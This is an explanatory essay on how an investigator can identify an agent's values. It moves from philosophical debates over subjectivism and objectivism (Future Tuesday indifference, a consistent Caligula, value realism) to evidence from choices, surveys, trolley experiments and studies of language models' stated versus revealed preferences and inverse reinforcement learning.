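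If there are no reasons, nobody has a reason to believe the sceptic. This obvious objection doesn't refute the view, because a claim can be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it. Streumer accepts the stranger consequence that nobody can fully believe his theory.

An investigator's findings can still be useful even if thorough scepticism is correct. A sceptic can agree that Anna wants a bakery and that selling the house is the best way to get one, and refuses only to add that she should therefore sell. If Anna only wants to know which choice would best serve her values, the investigator's report will be just as useful to her without the word "should".

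### Agony on a future Tuesday

If only his own present values count, Parfit's man should choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Subjectivists can try to avoid this result by predicting that he would stop being indifferent to Tuesday's pain if he imagined it vividly enough. That may be true of any real person, but Parfit can specify that this man would stay indifferent.

Street defends the subjectivist by asking what such a man would be like in detail. Her paper distinguishes two versions of the man, which Richard Chappell describes in the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In one, he stops being indifferent when Tuesday arrives, regrets having booked a painful operation for that day, and tries to cancel it. He is in conflict with himself, almost as if another person took over his body once a week, so it is hard to know whose values to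 consult.

In Street's other version, the man, whom she calls Indy, stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. He feels pain but remains calm, like a monk who has learned to detach himself from the heat of burning coals. If Indy doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, it seems sensible for him to schedule his pain for those days.

Chappell replies that Indy doesn't care about Tuesdays as such. If somebody locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. A proper test needs a man whose experiences are the same every day and who cares about the name of the day. Chappell therefore offers Indy a choice between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences:

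- intense suffering on Tuesday, with brainwashing to make him think that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain
- moderate suffering on Wednesday

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

Chappell's example removes Street's way of making the man seem sensible, but as Chappell says, his conclusion that the man is irrational still rests on intuition. A subjectivist can accept that the man has no reason today to avoid next Tuesday's agony, which most people will find hard to believe. Parfit can say that he does have a reason, since agony hurts just as much on Tuesdays. Yudkowsky can probably say so too, because the computation he describes takes account of whether people are happy and doesn't seem to make an exception for one day of the week. The thorough sceptic can't criticise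 the man's choice at all.

### The consistent Caligula

Caligula is a harder case, because the agony is other people's. Street accepts that if he really is consistent, he has most reason to make them suffer. But she says we should be wary of our reactions to him, because he is much less like real cruel people than he sounds. They usually have false beliefs about their victims, or other desires that their cruelty gets in the way of.

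Subjectivists can still say a good deal against Caligula. His victims have strong reasons to resist him, as does anyone who cares about them. Williams thought we could call a man who mistreats his wife selfish or brutal even if nothing in his motives gave him a reason to treat her better. Manne's *Not by Reasons Alone* (2011) also defends internal reasons, but argues that reasons are not the only ethical notion we need. On a view like this, Caligula is as cruel as he seems, even though he has no reason of his own to stop.

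Julia Markovits tries to avoid this concession in her 2014 book *Moral Reason*. She starts from a claim that subjectivists accept, that what an agent values after reasoning properly gives that agent reasons, and asks what could explain it. She answers that Caligula's ends matter because Caligula matters. But other people matter in the same way, so what they value must give him reasons too. If Markovits is right, Caligula's outlook is incoherent, so he is not a perfectly consistent agent.

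Sobel offers Caligula another explanation, which is that each agent's values give reasons to that agent. Caligula can apply this rule to everyone, including himself. He can agree that his victims have excellent reasons to escape, and that he would have the same reasons in their place, without accepting that their reasons give *him* a reason to let them go. Markovits suspects that nobody can recognise another person's reason without also seeing some value that gives everyone a reason. Sobel replies that a suspicion is not enough to show that Caligula contradicts himself.

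Markovits also objects that a person who cared only about stamps, and dismissed everything other people valued, would be dogmatic. This objection works against a collector who thinks stamps matter and nobody else's ends do, but not against one who admits that other people's ends give them reasons just as stamps give him reasons. Caligula can make the same admission. Sobel claims to have shown that somebody could reject Markovits's view without being inconsistent, which is enough for a coherent Caligula to remain possible. Sobel doesn't claim to have shown that Markovits is wrong about what matters.

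An objectivist can condemn Caligula on the grounds that his victims' pain gives him a reason to stop, whether or not he cares about it. But the objectivist must also accept that a man can know every ordinary fact, reason without error and still miss the most important truth about what to do. On Yudkowsky's view, what Caligula does is not right, although it may be what his own computation favours. Yudkowsky discusses a milder case in which three people find a pie and one of them, a psychopath, demands all of it. He replies that a fair division gives each person a third, whether or not everyone agrees, and admits that this may not persuade the psychopath.

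### The authority to say "stop"

Carlsmith thinks that all of this may leave out something important. He imagines bored men who come across a homeless man in an alley and beat him for fun. If a passer-by told them to stop, the command would seem to carry an authority that the men are obliged to recognise, even if they laugh at it. The passer-by would not be advising them on how to achieve their own goals, or just reporting a wish that they stop or threatening them.

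Thomas Hobbes distinguished command from counsel, and the philosopher Stephen Darwall has built on this distinction. If someone is standing on your toe, you can inform him that the world would be better by his own standards if he moved. You also have the authority to tell him to get off. Making a mistake doesn't by itself give other people this authority over you. If Bob refuses chemotherapy that he would want if he thought clearly, his friends can tell him that he is making a mistake, but it is less clear that they have the authority to order him to have it.

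This is a problem for idealising subjectivism even if the cruel men would regret the beating after enough reflection. Carlsmith recalls a subjectivist who argued that the Nazis had really wanted security and were pursuing it in a very confused way. It seems odd for our condemnation of the Nazis to depend on whether this is true. Even if it is, telling them so would be giving them advice rather than condemning them.

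Carlsmith gives two replies on the subjectivist's behalf. One is that objective values don't supply this authority by themselves either. Suppose it were objectively true that everyone should maximise pleasure. The passer-by could then tell the men they were failing to do so. Their mistake would be about what is valuable, rather than about what they would value on reflection, but it would still be unclear what entitled anybody to command them to stop. A defender of objective values needs a further account of obligation, which a subjectivist may be able to use too.

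His other reply sketches what the account might be. Agents who care about very different things, even paperclips and pleasure, can all do better under norms that prevent needless fighting and leave each room to pursue its own ends. Many such agents would have strong reasons to commit to these norms and enforce them. On this account, a passer-by who says "Stop" speaks for norms that the men also have reason to accept. The passer-by even shows them a kind of respect by commanding them, because this treats them as members of a community rather than as a natural hazard like an avalanche.

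This works best for agents who need one another's cooperation. The men in the alley live among people who could do the same to them. Caligula, an emperor with a loyal army, has much less to gain from a general rule against cruelty and might reasonably decide that he does better without it. Carlsmith suggests that the commitment could come from an idealised point of view, in which agents choose norms without knowing what position they will occupy. But a subjectivist would then have to explain why Caligula, who knows that he is emperor, should care what he would have chosen without knowing it. Carlsmith also doubts that shared norms fully capture his reaction to the beating, which is simply that it is wrong and has to stop.

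### Different values in a realist's world

Objectivists are often thought to have their own problem with people like Anna and Ben. If what is valuable doesn't depend on what anyone wants, it can seem that at least one of them must be wrong. In Schroeder's standard example, Ronnie and Bradley are invited to the same party. Ronnie has a reason to go because he loves dancing, and Bradley has a reason to stay away because he hates it. It would be strange to insist that one of them has misjudged the value of dancing.

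A realist can hold that enjoyment is good for everyone, so the same standard supports different actions for Ronnie, who will enjoy the party, and Bradley, who won't. But this doesn't explain attachments that seem to go beyond enjoyment, such as love for one's own children or devotion to a career. Thomas Nagel, though a realist about much else, thought that the value of such personal pursuits comes from the person, and that one would have to be "dotty" to locate it in the things themselves.

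Kirwin (2023) defends the dotty view in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*. She compares values to the contents of a professor's study. A janitor notices a banana skin among the waste paper, a botanist notices a rare orchid from Borneo, and a detective sees a possible crime scene. They notice different things because they have different kinds of expertise, but everything they notice is really there. Kirwin thinks people also have different kinds of "value-expertise". One person can hear what is good in Beethoven and another what is good in the blues, and parents are unusually well placed to see what is wonderful about their own children.

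Kirwin thinks that someone who dislikes peanut-butter-cup ice cream, her favourite, is missing something but hasn't made a mistake. She compares this person to someone who is colour-blind, who can't see certain things but need not have false beliefs about colour. Ronnie and Bradley have different reasons because their preferences differ. But Kirwin regards those preferences as abilities to perceive value, and she thinks the value they perceive ultimately gives each of them a reason.

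Kirwin's evidence is how it feels when tastes change. When she came to like Mark Rothko's paintings, she felt that they had always had a strange depth that she could only now see. She has also lost her taste for European art-house films, and she regards this as a real loss because she believes the films are as good as they ever were. Such feelings could mislead, since people may just be inclined to think well of whatever they like now, although Kirwin's regret about the films counts somewhat against that. She is arguing only that differences like Ronnie and Bradley's don't refute realism, not that realism is true.

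Some of these differences might be permanent. Kirwin suspects that she could not learn to love opera without weakening her socialist commitments, because she would have to immerse herself in its world and stop noticing the injustices there. Tolstoy saw those injustices so clearly that he found opera repulsive. A better society might remove some of these conflicts, for example by making it easier to raise children and also make great art. But Kirwin doubts that opera would still be opera without the culture that produced it.

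In the inheritance case, Kirwin's view allows Anna to see what is good about running a bakery and Ben to see what is good about family summers, without either being wrong. The per-agent position and Kirwin's realism can then recommend the same votes, but they differ when someone's values change. If Anna lost all interest in baking, a subjectivist might conclude that the bakery no longer had any value for her. Kirwin could reply that it was as valuable as before, but Anna could no longer see its value. Kirwin also thinks people can have reasons to protect values they can't appreciate. Someone who would be bored by an opera should give the ticket to someone who would love it, and Anna may likewise have a reason to protect Ben's summers even if they mean nothing to her.

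On this view, an agent can pursue something that has no value. Kirwin notes that a student who sees pink elephants among the professor's plants has no special expertise in pink elephants. A realist would presumably say that Caligula's delight in suffering is likewise a response to value that isn't there, and perhaps that the machine's devotion to paperclips is too.

On Kirwin's view, what Anna and Ben can each appreciate affects what each has reason to do, so an investigator has to study them, as on the subjectivist's view. The per-agent position, however, requires that the standard be the agent's own values, usually after some improvement. Anyone who adopts that position has to accept the verdicts in the first row of this table.

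| Standard | The paperclip maximiser | The consistent Caligula |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own values, as they are or after improvement | It should make paperclips. People who want to survive should stop it. | He should make others suffer. His victims, and anyone who cares about them, should stop him. |
| Parfit's objectivism | It has reasons not to harm people, if it is capable of responding to reasons at all. | He has a reason to stop, whether or not he could ever be moved by it. |
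| The fixed computation in *The Meaning of Right* | Making paperclips is right-for-it, but it is not right. | His cruelty is not right, even if his own computation favours it. |
| No correct standard | There is nothing it should do, although some actions would produce more paperclips. | There is nothing he should do, although some actions would cause more suffering. |

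## Recording what an agent says and what it chooses

If Ben's own values are the standard, an investigator needs evidence of what they are. Most of it comes from records of what Ben says he values and what he has chosen. Suppose he says that nothing matters more to him than family summers at the house, but he has spent only two of the last ten summers there. He may be exaggerating to sway Anna. Or he may mean it, and have stayed away because his employer never gave him leave in August. A record of choices is therefore incomplete unless it includes the options the agent turned down.

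### Choices and the consistency test

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying shoppers' preferences through what they buy, without asking them or guessing what they think. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods and buys one, that choice reveals a preference for it over the other. A shopper with consistent preferences won't later buy the rejected basket while the preferred one is still affordable. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a test of consistency that works for any list of prices and purchases.

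Suppose an agent has 10 to spend each week on bread and cheese. A basket of (2, 4) contains 2 loaves and 4 cheeses.

- In week one, a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2. The agent buys (2, 4), which costs 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10.
- In week two, a loaf costs 2 and a cheese costs 1. The agent buys (4, 2), which costs 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10.

At week one's prices, (4, 2) would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8, so the agent could have afforded a basket with more of both goods, such as (4.5, 2.5) for 9.5. If it always wants more of both, it prefers this bigger basket to (4, 2). But it bought (2, 4) instead, so it must also prefer (2, 4) to (4, 2). In week two, (2, 4) would have cost 8, and the same reasoning shows that the agent prefers (4, 2) to (2, 4). So no stable preference that always favors more of both goods fits both purchases.

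Now suppose the agent buys (4, 3) in week one and (3, 4) in week two. Each basket costs 10 when the agent buys it, but would have cost 11 in the other week. The agent could not afford either basket in the week it bought the other, so the purchases pass the test.

With a longer list, an investigator also has to look for loops, in which the purchases imply that the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Afriat proved that if there are no loops, a utility function on which more is always better can explain every purchase.

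Usually many utility functions fit the same purchases. Write x for the number of loaves and y for the number of cheeses. The purchases that passed fit an agent whose utility is the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y, which gives the baskets (4, 3) and (3, 4) a utility of 10 each. They also fit an agent whose utility is the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y + 0.5. This agent prefers (3, 4), with a utility of 10.5, to (4, 3), with a utility of 10. Subtracting 0.5 instead of adding it reverses the preference. The agent may well prefer one of the baskets, but these purchases aren't enough to identify which. Seeing what it buys in a week when it could afford either basket would help.

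Passing the test is sometimes too easy. If prices never changed and only the agent's budget grew, an agent that always spent everything would pass no matter what it bought. An agent that has values can still fail, because its tastes may have changed between the two weeks, or it may have misread a price or bought the cheese for a guest.

### When the choice depends on the menu

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in the 1990s that nobody can tell whether an agent's choices are consistent without knowing what the agent is trying to do. Suppose a host offers a guest the last slice of cake. The guest would like it but declines out of politeness. If there had been two slices, the guest would have taken one. Economists often assume that an agent who picks an option from a menu will still pick it after one of the other options is removed. The guest breaks this rule, but liking cake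 is consistent with not wanting to seem greedy.

An agent can also learn something from the menu. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance had also offered cocaine, the person might have gone home. They would like tea as much as before, but they would have learned something about their host from the extra option.

The usual reply is that the options need fuller descriptions. "Taking the last slice" and "taking a slice and leaving one" are different actions, so a guest can consistently choose the second over no cake, but no cake over the first. This seems the right way to understand the guest, but an investigator who can always add detail can make any set of choices consistent. The shopper who failed Afriat's test would pass if cheese bought in week one counted as a different good from cheese bought in week two. If every option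 belongs to only one menu, choices can never conflict, and an investigator can't use them to predict what the agent will choose from the next menu.

Someone therefore has to decide which differences between options count. The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two options as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. But then an investigator needs a view about which preferences are rational before inferring any preferences from choices. For example, Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays sees agony on Tuesday and agony on Wednesday as different options, while Parfit would say that the day makes no difference. An investigator could instead ask the agent which differences matter to it, as long as its answers are reliable.

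### How answers go wrong

Anna will probably inherit her mother's house only once, so her past choices include nothing quite like the decision she now faces, but if asked, she can say what she thinks about it in five minutes. Her answer may depend on how the question is worded, though. In a 1941 experiment, Donald Rugg found that 62% of Americans asked whether their country should allow public speeches against democracy said no, but only 46% of those asked whether it should forbid them said yes. Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, so it is hard to say how many of these people wanted to ban such speeches.

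People also give answers they expect others to approve of. Ben might tell Anna that he would not sell at any price, but write something else on an anonymous form. Even when nobody is listening, a generous answer doesn't commit people to anything, so they have little reason to work out whether they would act on it.

Agents may not know why they choose as they do. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Their explanations were sincere but wrong. Their choices were no better as a guide to their values, because presumably none of them cared where a pair had been in the row.

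### What people say they would pay

Economists have measured the effect of low stakes by comparing the amounts people say they would pay with the amounts they do pay. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that had used the same method to get both amounts. The studies provided 83 comparisons, and the median ratio of the hypothetical amount to the real one was 1.35. A few comparisons gave much higher ratios, which may be why economists had often estimated the ratio at two or three.

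*Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found a smaller average exaggeration of 21% across 77 studies. It also found that people answered less accurately when they chose between imaginary products at various prices than when they named a price, the reverse of what many researchers had assumed.

Exaggerating everything by a fifth would do little harm, because the order of a person's preferences would stay the same. But Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that people exaggerate more about public goods, such as clean rivers, than about things they would own. A survey might then suggest that someone cares more about rivers than about a new coat when their spending would suggest the opposite.

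Real payments are also biased, because they depend on how much money people have. Ben might be able to offer Anna only a small sum for her half of the house, while a property developer who didn't care about it could offer ten times as much. A record of what each paid would make the developer look more attached to the house than Ben.

### What people would do about an electric shock

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared what people say they would do in a moral dilemma with what people do. The dilemma was based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the experiment, 192 students came to a laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told each student that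 the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, as the students learned afterwards. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation and said whether they would press the button.

Among the students who only read about the mouse dilemma, 34% declined to redirect the shock, compared with 16% of those who thought they were facing it. All the students had also read ten other imaginary dilemmas and rated how appropriate it would be in each to sacrifice one victim for several. Among those who only read about the mice, students who approved more of such sacrifices were more likely to say that they would press the button, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no connection. For students facing the cages, the ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically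 distinguishable from 1. But those among them who approved more of sacrifice doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it.

The researchers suggest two explanations but tested neither. People may misjudge how they would act in a situation they have never experienced, or they may use hypothetical answers to display their virtue.

The experiment is weaker evidence against hypothetical answers than it appears. Different students faced the imaginary mice and the real ones. Only about 31 of the 192 students declined to press the button, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest connection between the students' choices and the ratings. On average, the students also thought there was a 55% chance that no shock would come, although accounting for their doubts didn't change the results. Colman, Gold and Pulford object in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley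 Problems* that the study never asked for a moral judgement of the mouse dilemma itself. A student can think pressing the button is right and still be unable to do it.

Later studies have found some connection between what people say they would do and what they do. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether to let two human volunteers receive a painful shock or have a third volunteer shocked instead. This time the shocks were real. Participants' answers to traditional imaginary dilemmas "moderately" predicted what they did. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes the connection as "only very modest".

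Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced shocks with money. He recruited 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley problems four or five years earlier. Each now had a one-dollar bonus and had to decide which of two tracks a trolley should take. The trolley would destroy any other participants' bonuses on that track, though in some problems one track was empty. One of the 15 problems, picked at random, counted for real. People who had consistently minimised deaths in the old problems were more likely to minimise lost bonuses. Those who had let more people die by doing nothing were more likely to let more bonuses be destroyed by doing nothing. But only about one participant in twenty let more bonuses be destroyed this way, so the second result depends on very few people. A dollar is also a small loss compared with a life. Still, if people's old answers can predict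 their choices several years later, those answers probably aren't just for show.

Participants in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* faced the same choice twice, and watched the volunteers receive their shocks in between. About a third switched, mainly to share out the pain. According to Bostyn, someone's first choice did not help predict their second. This can happen even when two thirds of people choose the same way both times, if one option is much more popular. For example, if 80% of people choose it each time and their two choices are unrelated, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% will switch.

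Someone who switched for the sake of fairness is like Sen's guest. The available actions were the same in both rounds, but "shock the same person again" is a different option from "shock this person for the first time". Participants' explanations also showed how easily an investigator could misread a single choice. Someone who let the pair receive the shock might have refused on principle to harm anyone. But one participant let it happen because they thought the pair at least had each other, and another because they did not want to interfere with fate. An investigator who saw only whether they intervened would have put all three in the same category.

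### Language models' answers and choices

Researchers have made similar comparisons with language models. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 questions about general principles and paired each with several concrete scenarios. They estimated a model's stated preference from how often it endorsed a principle when they asked the general question in ten different wordings. They estimated its revealed preference from how often it followed the principle in the scenarios. The deviation D is the difference between the two rates:

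D = |P(principle in the scenarios) − P(principle in general)|

If a model endorses a principle in nine of the ten wordings and follows it in half of the scenarios, D is |0.5 − 0.9| = 0.4. The average D was 0.371 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 had a D of 1, because it always endorsed one principle and always followed the other.

The questions themselves may cause some of these deviations. One general question is whether *people* care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model must choose, as Peter, between a woman who earns more and one who is better looking. A model could answer that most people care more about looks and still choose the higher earner without contradicting itself. Another general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in jobs. In the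 matching scenario, the model must complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he", with no neutral option.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such restrictions matter. It asked 24 models which of two values was more important, for many pairs from a list of 16 that included truthfulness and privacy. The models also chose between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas, where each action favoured some of the values over others. The study ranked each model's values from each set of answers and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It did this with and without letting the models answer that the two were equal or that it depended.

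| Comparing values | Choosing in dilemmas | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick one | Must pick one | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must pick one | Much higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Close to zero or negative for many models |

The match between what Llama said and what it chose rose from 0.2 to 0.7, although its choices in the dilemmas had not changed. Under the stricter rule, it had to rank values even when it had only a weak preference or none, and these forced answers hid the preferences that guided its choices. At least half of the apparent gap therefore came from how the question was asked.

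The low figures in the last row have a different cause. The researchers left out neutral answers when they ranked the values, and many models answered "equal" or "depends" so often in the dilemmas that too few definite choices remained for a reliable ranking. A correlation near zero may then mean that the models have no fixed order of values, and it doesn't show that they act against the values they state. "Depends" can also be the right answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, since most people would want to know who is asking and about what.

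Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's own stated ranking of values into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This rarely brought its choices closer to the ranking, and it consistently moved the choices of Anthropic's Claude models further away.

The length of an answer can also affect which values a model appears to hold. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred the values of small models from five families, both from their short decisions in everyday dilemmas and from the order in which they gave arguments when told to put the most important values first. The two sets of values were only weakly correlated. Asking for five arguments instead of ten or twenty also changed the order. These models are much smaller than current leading ones, but the result is a reason not to treat answers in any single format as a model's real opinion.

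In all these studies, the "revealed" preferences are answers to questions about imaginary situations, like the answers of the 83 students who only read about the mice. A model that picks the honest action in a written dilemma might act differently when it is running a company's email account.

### Naming the reason for a choice

An investigator often needs to know which features of an option an agent cares about, as well as which option it prefers. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave language models pairs of imaginary drugs, policies or software products. Each option had a low, medium or high score on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models picked an option and named the attribute that had mattered most.

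The researchers used 400 pairs to estimate how much weight each attribute had in a model's choices. Their formula was

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

where each d is the number of levels by which option A is better than option B on an attribute, each of the other βs is the weight of that attribute, and β₀ is any general leaning towards A. Suppose β₀ is 0 and the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, and drug B is two levels better on safety. Efficacy adds 1.5 in favour of A, and safety takes away 2. The log-odds are −0.5, which gives A a 38% chance, so the formula predicts B, with safety as the main reason.

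On new pairs, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. But the attribute a model named matched the one the formula picked out only 61.0% of the time. The models weren't naming attributes at random, because when the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, models named symmetry in only about 0.3% of cases.

Some of the mismatches occurred because two attributes mattered almost equally. The attribute the model named differed from the formula's top attribute in 42.0% of cases when the top two were closest, and in 11.0% when one was far ahead. The researchers also took 314 mismatches and removed one attribute at a time from the descriptions. Removing the formula's top attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. The formula was therefore the better guide to what the models' choices depended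 on, although removing its top attribute made no difference in the other 40.8% of cases.

### A test with a known answer

When an agent's explanation conflicts with its choices, it is usually hard to tell which of them the investigator has misread. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this difficulty by giving models preferences of known strength. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character gave five attributes random weights between −100 and +100 and picked the option with the higher weighted total. A character with a weight of +80 for ceiling height and −60 for floor area would tend to choose small flats with high ceilings.

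The models were given 50 of each character's choices but not the weights. They learned to choose much as the characters did. The weights that best explained the models' new choices correlated with the original weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights the models were using at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions of the models without this training gave reports that barely correlated with those weights (.10 and −.01), so common sense about what people want in a flat can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, because those choices weren't in the same conversation.

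A correlation of .54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, since .54 squared is about .29. When the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to .74 and .75, which is about 55% of the variation. Plunkett and colleagues say that the training also improved reports about preferences that the models had not learned in the experiment.

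The reports contain information about the models' choices, but it is less clear how the models produced the reports. A model that learned to choose like Macbeth might also have learned to describe Macbeth correctly, without being able to examine its own workings. The researchers leave this open. A reliable description is useful either way to an investigator who only wants to know how much weight a model gives each feature. The preferences in this experiment are also simpler than most values, since the weights given to five features of a flat are much easier to describe than what Ben feels about his mother's house.

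### Which record to trust

An agent's choices are usually better evidence than what it says when it understands its options, lives with the results and makes the same kind of decision often. A year of Anna's receipts is better evidence of what she likes to eat than her answers to a questionnaire about healthy food. Choices are also better evidence when the agent has a reason to impress whoever is asking. They still need checking for mistakes and for things the agent chose only as a means to something else.

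An agent's statements are more useful than its choices for decisions that it has never faced or will face only once. They can also help an investigator distinguish between motives that lead to the same choice and see which differences between options matter to the agent. The investigator can improve the answers by asking about particular cases, promising anonymity and letting the agent say that it has no preference. It also helps to test the agent's self-knowledge on questions whose answers can be checked, as Plunkett and colleagues did. If Anna accurately predicts how she will spend her next three months' wages, the investigator has more reason to trust her account of what she wants from the bakery, though she could still be wrong about her ambitions.

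Before concluding that an agent acts against its stated values, an investigator should check that its statements and choices concern the same thing. A general principle may not cover the particular case, and a view of what is right is different from a prediction of what one will do. The investigator can then reword the questions, reverse the order of the options, and allow neutral answers when recording both statements and choices. If the mismatch between them disappears when only the format changes, the measurement caused it. If the agent keeps giving neutral answers, it may have no definite preference, and forcing it to choose would then only create the appearance of one.

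The investigator could first ask Ben's employer whether Ben had ever applied for leave in August. If he had applied every year and been refused, his absence would not be evidence against what he says about the house. If he had never applied, the investigator could ask him why, and then see where he goes the next time he has August free.

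## Separating values from false beliefs and mistakes

Even an accurate record of what Ben says and does may not reveal what he values. Suppose he was free in August in most of the last ten years but went to the house only twice. He may care less about family summers than he says. He may care a great deal but wrongly believe that Anna wants the house to herself then. Or he may mean to go every year but put off booking until the trains are full. If a false belief or a bad habit kept him away, his absence isn't evidence that he cares less than he says, and he may still have good reason to keep the house.

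### Beliefs hidden in bets

Suppose someone offers an agent either 100 if it rains tomorrow or 100 if it stays dry, and the agent doesn't mind which. The obvious explanation is that it thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and values money equally in both. But perhaps it gives rain a chance of only 0.2 and values money four times as much in the rain, because it sells ice cream and earns nothing on wet days. Either explanation makes the two bets equally attractive:

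- with equal chances and equal values, 0.5 × 100 = 50 for rain and 0.5 × 100 = 50 for dry weather
- for the ice-cream seller, 0.2 × 400 = 80 for rain and 0.8 × 100 = 80 for dry weather

More bets on the weather won't show which explanation is right. A bet that pays x if it rains and y if it stays dry is worth 0.5x + 0.5y on the first explanation and 0.8x + 0.8y on the second. The second value is always 1.6 times the first, so both explanations predict the same ranking of such bets.

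Watching how the agent responds to evidence may not help either. Suppose a dark cloud doubles the odds of rain. If the agent started with even odds, they are now 2:1, so it will care twice as much about money in the rain as about money in the dry. The ice-cream seller's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, but money is worth four times as much to the seller in the rain, so the seller will also care twice as much about money in the rain.

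In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to work out an agent's probabilities and utilities from its choices, if the choices meet certain conditions. His method gives a single answer because he assumed that an outcome is worth the same whatever the state of the world. When this assumption is false, economists call the agent's utility state-dependent. The ice-cream seller's bets meet Savage's conditions, but someone using his method would wrongly conclude that the seller thinks rain has a chance of 0.5.

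The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. He described a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man may think her chances are even and still prefer a bet that pays if she lives to one that pays if a coin lands heads, because money would mean less to him without her. Someone who inferred his beliefs from his bets would wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably live. An investigator could ask him what he thinks her chances are, or find out what the surgeon told him, but would have to assume that he answers honestly or that he believed the surgeon.

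### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The investigator observes the agent's policy and assumes a behavioural model, which is a rule for how an agent with given rewards would act, then looks for rewards that would produce the observed policy under that rule. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that the inferred rewards need to be the agent's real ones if the aim is to find out what the agent prefers, but not if the aim is only to imitate it.

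The simplest behavioural model is an agent that always takes the best action. A more common one is an agent that takes better actions more often:

P(action) is proportional to e^(β × value of the action)

Here β measures how reliably the agent chooses the better action. If one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. The model allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, so if a man forgets his umbrella every time it rains, his forgetting counts as evidence that he likes getting wet.

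Some of the ambiguity in the inferred rewards is harmless. If rewards of 1, 2 and 5 explain an agent's behaviour, so do rewards of 2, 4 and 10, and the order of its preferences is the same. Adding 3 to every reward is usually harmless too, unless the agent can collect more rewards by making its task last longer.

If an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, every policy is optimal for it. An investigator who assumes only that the agent acts optimally therefore can't rule out that it cares about nothing. An investigator who uses the noisy model can, because that model predicts that such an agent would choose at random.

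Ambiguity can also come from observing the agent in too few environments. If a driver always takes the coast road to work, and it is both the shortest road and the prettiest, nobody can tell which matters to the driver. It would help to see which road the driver takes when roadworks make the coast road slower. If an agent always acts optimally, an investigator could remove this kind of ambiguity by watching it in every possible variation of its environment.

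Whether unlimited evidence can identify the rewards also depends on the behavioural model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. These methods usually assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In one of the paper's examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before it hits. The second shows a car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. Suppose the scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash would have a reward of −50. The first clip has a total reward of 0 and the second −1, so the usual assumption implies that people tend to prefer the clip of the car heading for the wall.

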